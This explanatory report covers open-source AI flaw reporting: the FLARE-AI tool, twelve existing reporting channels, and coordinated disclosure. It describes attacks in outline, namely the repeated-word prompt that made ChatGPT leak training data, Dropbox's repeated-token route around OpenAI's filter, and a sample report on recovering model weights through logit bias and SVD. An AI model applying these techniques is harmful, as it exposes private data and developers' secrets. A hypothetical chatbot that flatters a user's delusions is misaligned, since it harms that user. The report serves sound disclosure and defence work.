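# Open-source tools for reporting AI flaws to developers, deployers and regulators

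## Why AI flaws often reach only one of the parties who need to know

AI flaw reporting is the practice of telling the organisations behind an AI system that something is wrong with it. The reporter may be a security researcher, an academic or an ordinary user, and often has no tie to the companies involved. Software security has had procedures for such reports for about thirty years. General-purpose AI systems, which answer questions and write text or code on almost any subject, have no equally established procedures, but open-source tools intended to provide them have begun to appear. The main one, FLARE-AI (short for Flaw Reporting for AI), came out on 1 July 2026. It turns one standard form into a report meant for every organisation that the flaw concerns.

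A flaw found in 2023 illustrates how many organisations may need to know about a single problem. In July of that year Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that when a prompt told ChatGPT to say one word over and over, the model behind it, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, would repeat the word several hundred times and then drift into unrelated text. Nearly three weeks later Nasr's team compared some of that text with a public dataset and found long passages that matched word for word. The model was emitting pieces of its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. The team also searched a sample of 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised personal information in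 16.9% of the outputs tested. According to its blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November.

OpenAI needed to know about the flaw, as did any company that had built a product on GPT-3.5, and perhaps the authorities that enforce data protection law. Dropbox had built such a product and already knew part of the problem. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) recounts that in April 2023 Dropbox's security staff found that long repeated sequences in a prompt made OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and produce nonsense. Dropbox published the finding that summer but took the output for hallucination, or text the model had made up. In early August several other people came across the same trick, and they too did not recognise the output as training data. Nasr's team sent early drafts to the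 makers of the open models it had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, but its list of advance recipients includes no company that used GPT-3.5 in a product.

### Four words for what goes wrong

People who handle problems with AI come from different professions and use different words. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the tool, settles on four terms. The examples here are illustrations.

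| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours of an AI system that make it possible to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or similar matters | An image generator whose maker promises no demographic bias draws nearly every doctor as a man |
| Incident | An event in the world that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A chatbot gives bad mental health advice and the user comes to harm |
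| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the word safety engineers use | A model that reads medical scans makes more errors for one racial group, and a hospital is about to install it |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the word security professionals use, usually of something an attacker could exploit | GPT-3.5 emits personal data when someone asks it to repeat a word |

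"Flaw" is the umbrella term, and it applies regardless of whether anyone meant harm or harm has happened yet. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition but are used by different professions. More than one term can also apply to the same fault. For example, if a stranger had used a leaked phone number to harass its owner, the GPT-3.5 vulnerability would also have led to an incident.

The definition of a flaw determines whose expectations count. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had defined it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that a developer documents for its model. This lets people who report flaws point to the developer's own documentation. It also lets a developer rule out most reports in advance by documenting very little, and Cattell and colleagues concede that many reports would not apply to a bare model released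 for others to build on. The later definition closes this loophole by including "implied policy", but it leads to arguments about what a company has implied.

### Who can do something about it

The developer, which builds the model, can address the cause of a flaw by retraining the model, or add filters while it works on a better fix. A deployer uses the model in a product or service, and may or may not have built it. Dropbox could not retrain GPT-3.5, but it could screen what its users typed and limit the length of the answers, two precautions that Breitenbach and Wood recommend. A deployer has no reason to take such precautions against a flaw it never hears about.

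A coordinator takes reports from outside and manages contact among the affected parties. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Regulators cannot repair a model, but they can demand an explanation, order a change or impose a fine where the law gives them the power. They may also notice that several companies have the same problem. Incident databases, which are usually public, keep records of cases so that others can learn from them.

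### How software security does it

Software companies get reports through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, and they agree to keep the flaw secret for a set period, often 90 days, while the company prepares a fix. The finder then publishes the flaw. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and the secrecy keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before then. If the flaw is in a component shared by many products, a coordinator can contact all the companies that make them and hold them to the same disclosure date.

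Publication works because everyone can refer to the fault by the same name. Since 1999 a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has given known vulnerabilities their own numbers. The MITRE Corporation manages it, authorises other organisations to issue numbers within their own field, and settles disputes. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database adds the affected products, the kind of weakness and a severity score, all in standard form, so a company can quickly check whether it is affected. Cattell and colleagues point out that those additions became formal only in the mid-2000s.

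The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, and US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure led companies to release patches much faster.

### Where AI does not fit

Nasr's team followed this procedure almost exactly with OpenAI, so it can work for AI. But it depends on some assumptions about software that don't hold for AI systems.

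Reporting a flaw assumes that the recipient can repeat what the reporter did and see the same thing, but language models choose their words partly at random. Of the memorised passages that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT, over 93% appeared only once across all their queries, and the yield varied more than a hundredfold depending on which word the prompt asked ChatGPT to repeat. An engineer at OpenAI who tried the prompt a few times with an unlucky word could have concluded in good faith that nothing was wrong. A deeper difficulty is that everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report of one email missed by a spam filter is useless, and thousands of missed emails may call only for more training data, but a method that gets past the filter every time is very useful to report. For cases between these, somebody has to show how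 often the bad output occurs on a fair sample of inputs, and the company may dispute the sample.

CVE entries also depend on identifying which version of a product has the fault. Most people use AI models through a website or programming interface that the company runs. The company can change the model without announcing it, users cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw once it is fixed. Online services in general seldom get CVE numbers, partly for these reasons.

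The CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or a service stops. A hiring model that marks down women causes none of these, so its flaw falls outside the definition. Even attacks on machine learning have been treated inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues found two CVE numbers for vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems themselves, while a way to fool the malware detector of the security company Cylance received a note from the CERT Coordination Center but no CVE number. Cattell and colleagues class the ChatGPT leak as a systematic error, under the heading of error reports, although its finders call it a vulnerability and it looks like a clear breach of confidentiality.

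The assumption that a repair exists is the hardest to defend. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes the exploit, a request to repeat a word, from the vulnerability: the model had memorised its training data, and a prompt could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. Blocking the request leaves the vulnerability in place, as became clear within two months. OpenAI began to refuse prompts that repeated a single token, the short unit of text that a model reads, but in January 2024 Dropbox found that repeating a sequence of tokens still extracted training data. OpenAI extended the filter within days of Dropbox's report. ChatGPT also started to flag requests to repeat words forever as a breach of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. This may deter people from idly copying the exploit, but it also means that outsiders must break the rules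 to check whether the repair holds.

### Why flaws transfer

A transferable flaw found in one AI system is likely to be present in others. Nasr's team believed that its attack on ChatGPT was specific to that model, because the attack had failed on the other commercial models the team tried. Dropbox's variant then worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood wrote that it also worked on popular open-source models, and said they would publish the evidence in a later post.

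An experiment in the original paper helps explain why this happens. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from the chat model and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It produced the missing ending in 3.5% of cases. Given the same openings, a related model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, which had probably gone through different later training, produced the ending in 75% of cases. Both models had memorised the same material, so the memorisation most likely happened in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and the later stages only hid it. Any model built from the same pre-training may carry the same passages, even if it behaves differently in conversation.

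Models that weren't built from the same base model can share flaws too. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Ruth Appel, one of the researchers behind the 2025 proposal for coordinated reporting, attributes this to similar training data and architectures. A flaw in a single model may also concern firms that the reporter has never heard of. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor.

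Because a flaw in one AI system can also affect others, reporting it widely is both more useful and more dangerous. Once the flaw is public, attackers can try it on any system that has not yet been fixed, including those whose makers had no warning.

People who report AI flaws are badly placed to alert everyone who needs to know. They tend to study one system. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that "they're not looking across all the vendors". Those who suspect a wider problem must find each company's reporting channel and fill in its form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some companies may not have a channel. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure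 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says outsiders often cannot report jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to the developer.

The first recipient could pass the report on, but the others who need it are its competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with one another, even where their models could plausibly have the same fault. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, so their evidence about the obstacles is good, but they don't estimate how many reports stop at one company. McIlvenny gives no figure either, saying only that many flaws have probably gone unreported.

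### The 2025 proposal and what exists of it

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and 33 co-authors from machine learning, security, law and other fields proposed a remedy in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel set out the remedy's main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Reporters would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. For bad outputs, the report would also include a measure of how often they appear, which addresses the objection about the spam filter.

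Developers and deployers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. People could report flaws anonymously through a proper reporting interface instead of the email address that many companies offer. The programmes would include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and companies could add bounties for good reports.

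The third part is a new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and send them to whichever training-data suppliers, developers, model-hosting sites, app makers and government agencies could act on them. It would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws, handle requests for more time, and release the report to the public at the end. This would extend the software coordinator's job to flaws that are not security faults. The center would depend heavily on trust, because it would know about dangerous flaws before anyone had repaired them and the recipients of its reports would be rivals. In April 2025 Stanford HAI reported that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot.

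FLARE-AI creates the standard report and handles part of the delivery. It suggests recipients based on what the reporter enters, though the version released in July 2026 could deliver only to a few organisations that had agreed to take part. It cannot grant anyone a safe harbour. It is also stateless, meaning that it keeps no copy of a report on its own servers. Longpre and colleagues consider this a protection, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. But without a copy, FLARE-AI cannot follow up with a company that fails to answer, or decide whether another should get an extra month.

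For security vulnerabilities, the CERT Coordination Center can do that work, and it is one of the destinations FLARE-AI connects to. The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, which the White House (2026) announced in July. The executive order behind it, printed in the Federal Register (2026), describes scanning for software vulnerabilities and distributing patches, which is of little help with a biased model or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

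Three members introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June, followed by a substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). The bill defines an AI flaw in almost the same words as the FLARE-AI paper and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop a national database for voluntary reports. It asks the institute to consider how reports should circulate, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for contacting the affected companies or setting an embargo. No institution yet has that responsibility for flaws outside security.

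## What existing reporting channels accept and ask for

People who find an AI flaw have to choose among channels that developers, security organisations and volunteer projects set up separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these channels while designing FLARE-AI. The channels a reporter can use depend heavily on the kind of flaw. Several that accept a wide range of problems have no process for telling the companies responsible.

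### How the 12 channels compare

The survey covers twelve of the channels most discussed in the field. Four belong to developers: one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI. Three belong to security organisations: the CERT Coordination Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and MITRE, whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI systems. Three more are public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies built by independent researchers. The remaining two are 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, and a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When Longpre and colleagues looked at the OECD framework, the public could not submit anything through it, but some governments, including the Dutch, used it to share information internally.

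The survey covers 12 channels chosen by prominence, so it leaves out Microsoft's AI bounty programme and some of CISA's forms. Its counts hold for the 12 channels but may not hold for others.

Longpre and colleagues recorded which problems and systems each channel covers, how many fields its form has, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens to a report after submission. They then checked each form against a list of nearly 30 kinds of information, such as the severity of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and whether it is already public. They counted an item only if the form explicitly asks for it or the recipient can infer it from the submission.

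The table gives their results for eight channels. Bugcrowd and HackerOne are companies that run reporting programmes for others. Where the number of fields is a range, some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Channel | Accepts | AI systems covered | Required fields (all fields) | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities | OpenAI's | 4 (7) | No |
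| OpenAI, Report Content form | Safety incidents | OpenAI's | 6–9 (12–15) | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne form | Vulnerabilities | Anthropic's | 5 (9–20) | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Any | 13 (23–29) | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | Any | 18–20 (28–45) | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | Any | 15 (53) | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | Any | 6 (13–19) | No |
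| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | Any | 7 (19) | Yes |

Only three of the 12 channels allow anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Nine have a path to public disclosure, and eight have processes for coordinating with other organisations. Those eight include Anthropic's and Google's forms and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form. The figure of eight counts organisations that have a policy and doesn't show how often they pass a report on.

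OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has the fewest fields, with 7, of which 4 are required. The ATLAS form has the most, with 53, of which 15 are required. CISA requires the most fields, at 18 to 20. The length of a form is a poor guide to how much the recipient learns. OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 of the kinds of information on the list, the 53 ATLAS fields cover 19, and the OECD's 29 fields cover 21. OpenAI's form can be short partly because it doesn't need to ask who built the system.

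Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, most of them on 20 July 2025, so the counts may now be out of date. AVID has narrowed the range of systems it covers, and the AI Incident Database has published new editorial rules.

### Five problems with the channels

Longpre and colleagues identify five problems from the survey and their talks with experts, one of which is that people can't find the channels. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic, and even more did not know of coordinators such as CISA. The researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish later, and who else would see the report. Zhu and colleagues link this confusion to the number of jailbreaks posted on social media.

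Even people who know which company to contact often can't tell which flaws a reporting channel accepts. Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them, and sends complaints about content to other channels. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same problem.

Channels also sort problems by different taxonomies, or lists of categories. Anthropic's form classifies the flaw and the attacker's tactics, OpenAI's content form classifies the harm, and CISA's form classifies the impact. The CERT Coordination Center's form has no taxonomy. Databases also use the same words differently. In AVID's *Database*, an "issue" is a report based on one or a few examples. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses "issue" for an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody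 has detected. AVID uses "report" for a documented occurrence of a failure, while the AI Incident Database uses it for a source document, such as a news article. Software that copied labels from one database to the other would misfile many of the records.

Forms often don't ask for the information recipients need for triage. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and where the user was, because local law may matter. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Adding fields would help recipients but make people less likely to finish the form.

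Poor coordination is the most important problem for transferable flaws. Organisations that share reports have no common machine-readable format. Only the CERT Coordination Center and Google ask whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

The last problem is that some evidence of flaws, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess. Of the 12 channels, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on such material.

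The team that listed these problems also built FLARE-AI, which has a feature to address each one. That is a reason to read the list with some care, though anyone can check most of the comparison by opening the forms. The claim that long or confusing forms discourage reporting has weaker support, because it is based on what researchers told the team, and the survey doesn't measure how many people gave up on filing a report.

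### Three hard cases

Three invented examples show how much depends on scope.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets instructions for making a dangerous chemical out of models from three companies. Each developer's form covers only its own systems, so the researcher must file three reports, and Google may treat the one it receives as a content complaint that belongs elsewhere. The CERT Coordination Center seems the best choice because it takes vulnerabilities in any system and could contact all three companies, although a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text is a borderline vulnerability by software security standards. 0DIN is built for this kind of flaw and also coordinates with the affected companies. CISA's form is for security incidents, so it would fit only if someone had used the jailbreak in an attack.

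AVID would also accept the jailbreak, and its 2026 list has about 50 reports of jailbreaks and similar attacks that work on multiple models. The AI Incident Database would normally file the jailbreak as an issue. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a demonstration becomes an incident only if someone exploits the weakness, or if a real target comes close to harm and something outside the system prevents the harm. AIAAIC is unsuitable for an unpublished flaw because its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires links to news coverage, research or other published material.

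Suppose a chatbot keeps agreeing with a man who believes he has been chosen for a secret mission, until he stops sleeping and leaves his job. The CERT Coordination Center, CISA and the developers' vulnerability forms are all unsuitable because the case involves no attacker or break-in. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, the natural place to report it is OpenAI's Report Content form, which is meant for ordinary users and covers output that doesn't match expectations or policy. But it is the only developer's form in the survey with neither a process for sharing reports nor a path to publication, so other companies with equally flattering chatbots would probably not hear of the case.

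The AI Incident Database could record the man's case as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for signs such as repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury, and say a false or offensive answer is not enough. The case would also need a public source. A first-hand social media post can serve if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. AVID could accept a transcript of the conversation as an "issue", or a test of how often the model endorses delusions as a "measurement".

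Neither database captures the scale of the problem well from one man's story alone. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that flattery can seem minor in a single conversation but be severe across a society.

Finally, suppose a language model gives otherwise identical job applications lower scores when they have women's names. The CERT Coordination Center, CISA and the vulnerability forms are again the wrong places to report this. OpenAI's content form might take one biased answer, but one low score proves very little because the bias shows only over many applications. The AI Incident Database would classify the test result as an issue, and would record an incident once an employer used the model to turn down an identifiable group of applicants.

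AVID's definition of a vulnerability covers the case, since its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* includes unintentional failures such as demographic bias. AVID's older documentation uses gender bias in BERT, an early language model, as its standard example. Two separate reports support the BERT record, and each measures the bias in a different setting with its own data and metric. AIAAIC would also take the case once somebody had published it. But when Longpre and colleagues surveyed AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, none had a process for passing reports to other organisations. A reporter who used only these three could get the bias into the public record without the developer hearing about it.

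### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public around the end of 2020 and collects cases in which AI has allegedly caused harm or nearly done so. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit project, maintains it. The site's *Contact and Follow* links lead to the code, which is under the permissive MIT licence, and to a download of the complete database. The site also has a public page for reviewing pending submissions.

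At first the database accepted only events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that within two years, the review queue had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet caused harm. The project now labels such submissions "issues". This is why Longpre and colleagues could list hazards and vulnerabilities as within its scope, even though an unexploited flaw normally gets no incident record of its own.

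The submission form asks mainly about a published document: its web address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor then decides what the document shows. Atherton and McGregor's guide, whose second version took effect on 1 October 2026, gives editors five questions:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
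- Does at least one source support the essentials?

To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company leaks staff data collected for an AI project because ordinary access controls failed, the leak isn't attributed to the AI. A near miss counts if someone outside the system prevented the injury, such as a worker who cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

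For a new incident, an editor writes a short title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the alleged developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The editor keeps words such as "allegedly" in unproven claims. If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the new document to the existing record. Later lawsuits and recalls usually go in that record too, so that one event doesn't become several incidents. Editors can add corrections, and they may remove an incident if later evidence no longer supports the claim that AI was involved.

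The new version keeps the distinction between incidents and issues. It adds detail on AI agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps by themselves, and on campaigns made up of many smaller events. Little has changed since the survey for someone with an unpublished flaw, because the database still requires a publicly available document and its editors don't undertake to negotiate a fix with the developer.

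The records are more useful for learning about past failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies them by type of risk and severity of harm, and directs anyone reporting a new incident to the original database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Atherton and McGregor also warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language sources are probably overrepresented, so the number of incidents linked to a company does not measure how safe its products are.

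### The AI Vulnerability Database

AVID resembles a catalogue of software flaws. It records how particular models and tools fail, whether or not the failure has hurt anyone. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs it with the help of volunteers.

AVID keeps two kinds of record. A report describes one occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and a vulnerability describes a failure that recurs. Reports come in four types, according to the strength of their quantitative evidence. An issue is based on one or a few examples, and an advisory on several incidents. A measurement has data and a metric, and a detection is a measurement that passes a set threshold or a statistical test. The type shows readers whether somebody has measured the failure or only seen it happen, which is useful for AI models whose output varies between attempts.

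People can submit a failure to AVID through a form or propose a new record on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. AVID says its team reviews form submissions and credits the people who send them. According to the documentation of modsys, a separate tool that can send reports to AVID, an editor puts the submission into AVID's standard structure, publishes a file for review, makes corrections, assigns categories and moves it into the database. The editor would then turn the report into a new vulnerability record or merge it with an existing one. Under the plans described in *Backend*, an older AVID page, disputes over reports would take place in public on GitHub.

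That final step is on hold. AVID relaunched its database in 2026, but Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that it will add no new vulnerability records for now because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. New submissions remain reports, so AVID isn't currently grouping new occurrences of the same failure under one vulnerability number, the way the CVE catalogue does for software. A company that wants to know whether a new jailbreak is a version of an old one has to compare the reports itself.

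The relaunch also narrowed AVID's scope from any machine-learning system to general-purpose AI, including the models, the tools for building with them, and the applications and agents built on top. Older records stay in the database as legacy entries. A bank's credit-scoring model fell within the scope that Longpre and colleagues recorded in 2025, but it would probably no longer qualify unless it was built on general-purpose AI.

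Majumdar counts 277 new reports in the release. They include CVE entries for AI software, jailbreak scans from 0DIN, results from automated testing tools, and failures reported by companies such as the security firm Wiz. Several dozen come from tests of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two of those tests use the kind of repeated-word prompt that made GPT-3.5 leak its training data. AVID's definition still covers bias, but most of the new reports concern security or jailbreaks.

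Much of this material comes from other databases and scanning software, and AVID's new tools will make it easier to import. Its Python library can convert CVE entries, ATLAS case studies and test results into AVID records. It can also draft a report from a single web address. Majumdar presents this feature as a solution to the long submission form, which nearly all of AVID's early submitters found tiresome.

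AVID used to sort every record under its own headings of security, ethics and performance. Its *Taxonomy Library* now includes that scheme as one of several, all stored in a standard format, so an organisation can apply its own categories to the same evidence. Other services can reuse the records too. VulnCheck's *AI Vulnerability Database* (2025) indexes AVID within a larger collection of security data. Security teams that already search that collection can find AI failures there if someone has reported them to AVID or AVID has imported them.

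## What a standard flaw report contains

FLARE-AI's form accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system, including incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities. Reporters don't have to know these terms or work out whether their problem is in scope. They answer plain questions, and the software uses the answers to classify the report and choose what to ask next. The resulting format is a proposed standard, and the International Organization for Standardization was still developing its own for AI incident reports when the FLARE-AI paper came out.

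### Two questions and four types of report

Visitors to the home page can file a report or browse a guide that explains when to use each of 15 reporting systems. Zhu and colleagues count eight steps in filing a report.

Step 1 consists of yes/no questions. One asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, such as to people, rights, property or infrastructure. Another asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. A third asks about sexual images of children, and those cases are handled outside the normal process. The answers about harm and intent can combine in four ways, and Longpre and colleagues name four types of report. They don't print a grid matching the types to the combinations, but the names fit in only one sensible way.

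| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No obvious malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident: a criminal uses a jailbreak to get a chatbot's help with a fraud | Real-world incident: a chatbot feeds a man's delusions until he leaves his job |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability: a researcher finds a jailbreak and nobody has used it | Hazard: a hiring model gives women lower scores in a test |

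Reporters can usually answer the harm question from what they know. The intent question is harder because the answer depends on what somebody could do, and an imaginative reporter can say yes to almost anything. The chatbot case in the table involves no attacker, but a scammer could exploit the chatbot's readiness to agree, so two honest reporters could file the case as different types. The word "could" also broadens the usual meaning of a security incident to include a flaw that caused harm by accident, if an attacker might have used it.

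### From the affected system to the finished file

Step 2 covers the reporter's contact details and the affected system. Reporters can choose "unknown" if they can't tell which model they were using. If they select a system, they see links to its developer's terms of service and usage policies when they later reach the question about which policy the flaw may violate. These links are useful because few people know a company's policies well enough to cite one.

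In the next steps, the reporter gives the type of harm, a written description and evidence. The harm categories come before the description so that they can guide it. These categories are adapted from AIAAIC's taxonomy and include physical, psychological, economic, environmental and reputational harm. Choosing one opens a list of narrower categories. For example, the list under "psychological" includes harassment, abuse and intimidation, with a definition.

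The categories for the flaw itself draw on the top-ten lists of AI risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. These lists suit a jailbreak or a data leak better than a biased hiring model. Since the code is meant to be open, other organisations can add categories or substitute a different taxonomy. This helps a hospital or a bank with its own needs, but every substitution makes reports harder to compare, which was one of the problems the tool was designed to solve.

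Some questions appear only after certain answers. If a reporter says that someone with bad intent could use the flaw, they see questions about attackers, such as what access they would need and what they would want. The form also has fields for steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, an estimate of how common the problem is, and the reporter's plans for publication.

In step 8 the reporter downloads the report and sees a list of organisations that might receive it. The software has already ticked the ones that match the earlier answers, and the reporter can change the selection.

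### What reporters and recipients wanted

Longpre's team showed early versions of the form to 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included AI developers, security researchers, academics, child safety groups, vulnerability coordinators and people who run incident databases. The team asked them which fields were missing or unnecessary, which should be required, when to offer a menu instead of a text box, and how recipients would like to receive reports. In some sessions, security researchers used the prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier.

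People who find flaws wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would put others off, but the people who receive reports wanted details. Developers, for instance, asked for a session identifier so they could find the conversation in their logs. They also wanted to know whether the flaw appeared in the API, on a testing page or in another company's product.

As a compromise, the form has a few required fields and many optional ones. Zhu and colleagues report six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, although elsewhere in the paper they give six to eight required fields and describe the long version as having up to 30 fields in total. The form highlights useful optional fields. It also explains technical terms when the user points at them, because the team wanted both ordinary users and specialists to be able to complete it.

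Four changes show how the experts affected the design:

- The prototype had a single scale for severity. After the academic researchers' point about flattery, the form now asks for separate ratings for individuals and society.
- The prototype used "real-world" to mark off incidents from potential flaws. Vulnerability coordinators found this ambiguous, since a flaw in a product is already in the real world. The new question asks whether harm has already occurred.
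- Contact details were compulsory at first, which ruled out anonymous reports. They became optional, with an explanation of why it helps to leave them.
- The heading "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the old wording sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter.

Other objections are harder to settle by rewording. In a section called "responsible factors", reporters state what caused the flaw, such as the training data or the system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company gives a model). Academic researchers pointed out that outsiders often can't know this, especially with closed systems. They suggested making the section optional and asking for a best guess. They were also unsure whether a reporter should select every model a flaw affects or whether there was some way to say that it is widespread. This question is central to a tool built around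 transferable flaws, but the paper records no specific change in response.

The compromise makes optional some of the information recipients need most. The paper lists the core fields as a reporter identifier, the system, the classification of the flaw, a description, the categories of impact and a timestamp. Steps to reproduce the flaw are optional, and so is its public disclosure status, which recipients had called critical. An engineer can therefore receive a report with every required field filled in and still need to question the reporter, which may be impossible if the reporter is anonymous. How often this happens depends on how many people fill in the optional fields. Longpre and colleagues have no figures on that and leave measuring the effect on triage to future work.

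### JSON and JSON-LD

FLARE-AI produces the report in two file formats, JSON and JSON-LD. JSON is a common plain-text format for data that software can read. Each item has a name and a value, so a line in a flaw report might be `"severity": "high"`. A value can also be a list or a group of further items. A company that receives a thousand of these files can sort them by severity automatically.

JSON doesn't define what the names mean. One organisation may use "severity" for harm to people and another for damage to a computer system, and a program can't distinguish the two. JSON-LD (LD stands for "linked data") deals with this by linking each name to a published vocabulary. For general items such as the report's title, description and author, FLARE-AI uses Schema.org, which many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. It has its own vocabulary for items specific to AI flaws.

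JSON-LD can also use web addresses as identifiers. If two reports use the same identifier for a model, a program can match them to the same model even if the reporters spelled its name differently. This works only if everyone uses the same identifiers. Even with a published vocabulary, recipients still have to set up their software to interpret FLARE-AI's terms before it can do much with them. The JSON-LD file also contains the plain JSON report for recipients that don't use linked data.

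### The sample report

The paper prints one report in full, dated 18 September 2025. The report describes an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model. It appears to be based on research published in 2024 by a team that included Carlini and Nasr, who had worked on the ChatGPT data leak.

The attack exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. The model first turns the text so far into a list *h* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension. Its last layer multiplies *h* by a table of weights, *W*, to produce a list *z* of scores, or logits, one for every token that could come next. Since *z* = *Wh*, every list of scores is a combination of the same *d* columns of *W*, and *d* is far smaller than the number of possible tokens, which is in the tens of thousands. An attacker who collects enough lists can use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the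 independent directions in them. There are *d* of these directions, and the attacker can use them to recover *W*, apart from a choice of coordinates.

OpenAI's programming interface gave probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token they chose. An attacker could combine these two features to work out the full list of scores. The sample lists hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ in the recovered weights.

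The table below goes through the file, with the names of some fields simplified.

| Field | Content of the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date and identifier | A title with the company and model, a time, and a random code | Tells one report from another |
| Description | An account of the attack in the reporter's words | Explains the flaw to a person |
| AI system | OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground), version GPT-3.5-Turbo | Identifies what is affected |
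| Severity and prevalence | High; uncommon | Helps recipients set priorities |
| Impacts and specific harm types | "Documented"; privacy compromise through extraction of proprietary information | Classifies the harm |
| Report type | Malicious use; real-world incidents | Sorts the report |
| Policy violation | The expectation that weights stay secret, and possibly the terms of service | Says why this is a flaw |
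| Author | An email address | Allows follow-up |
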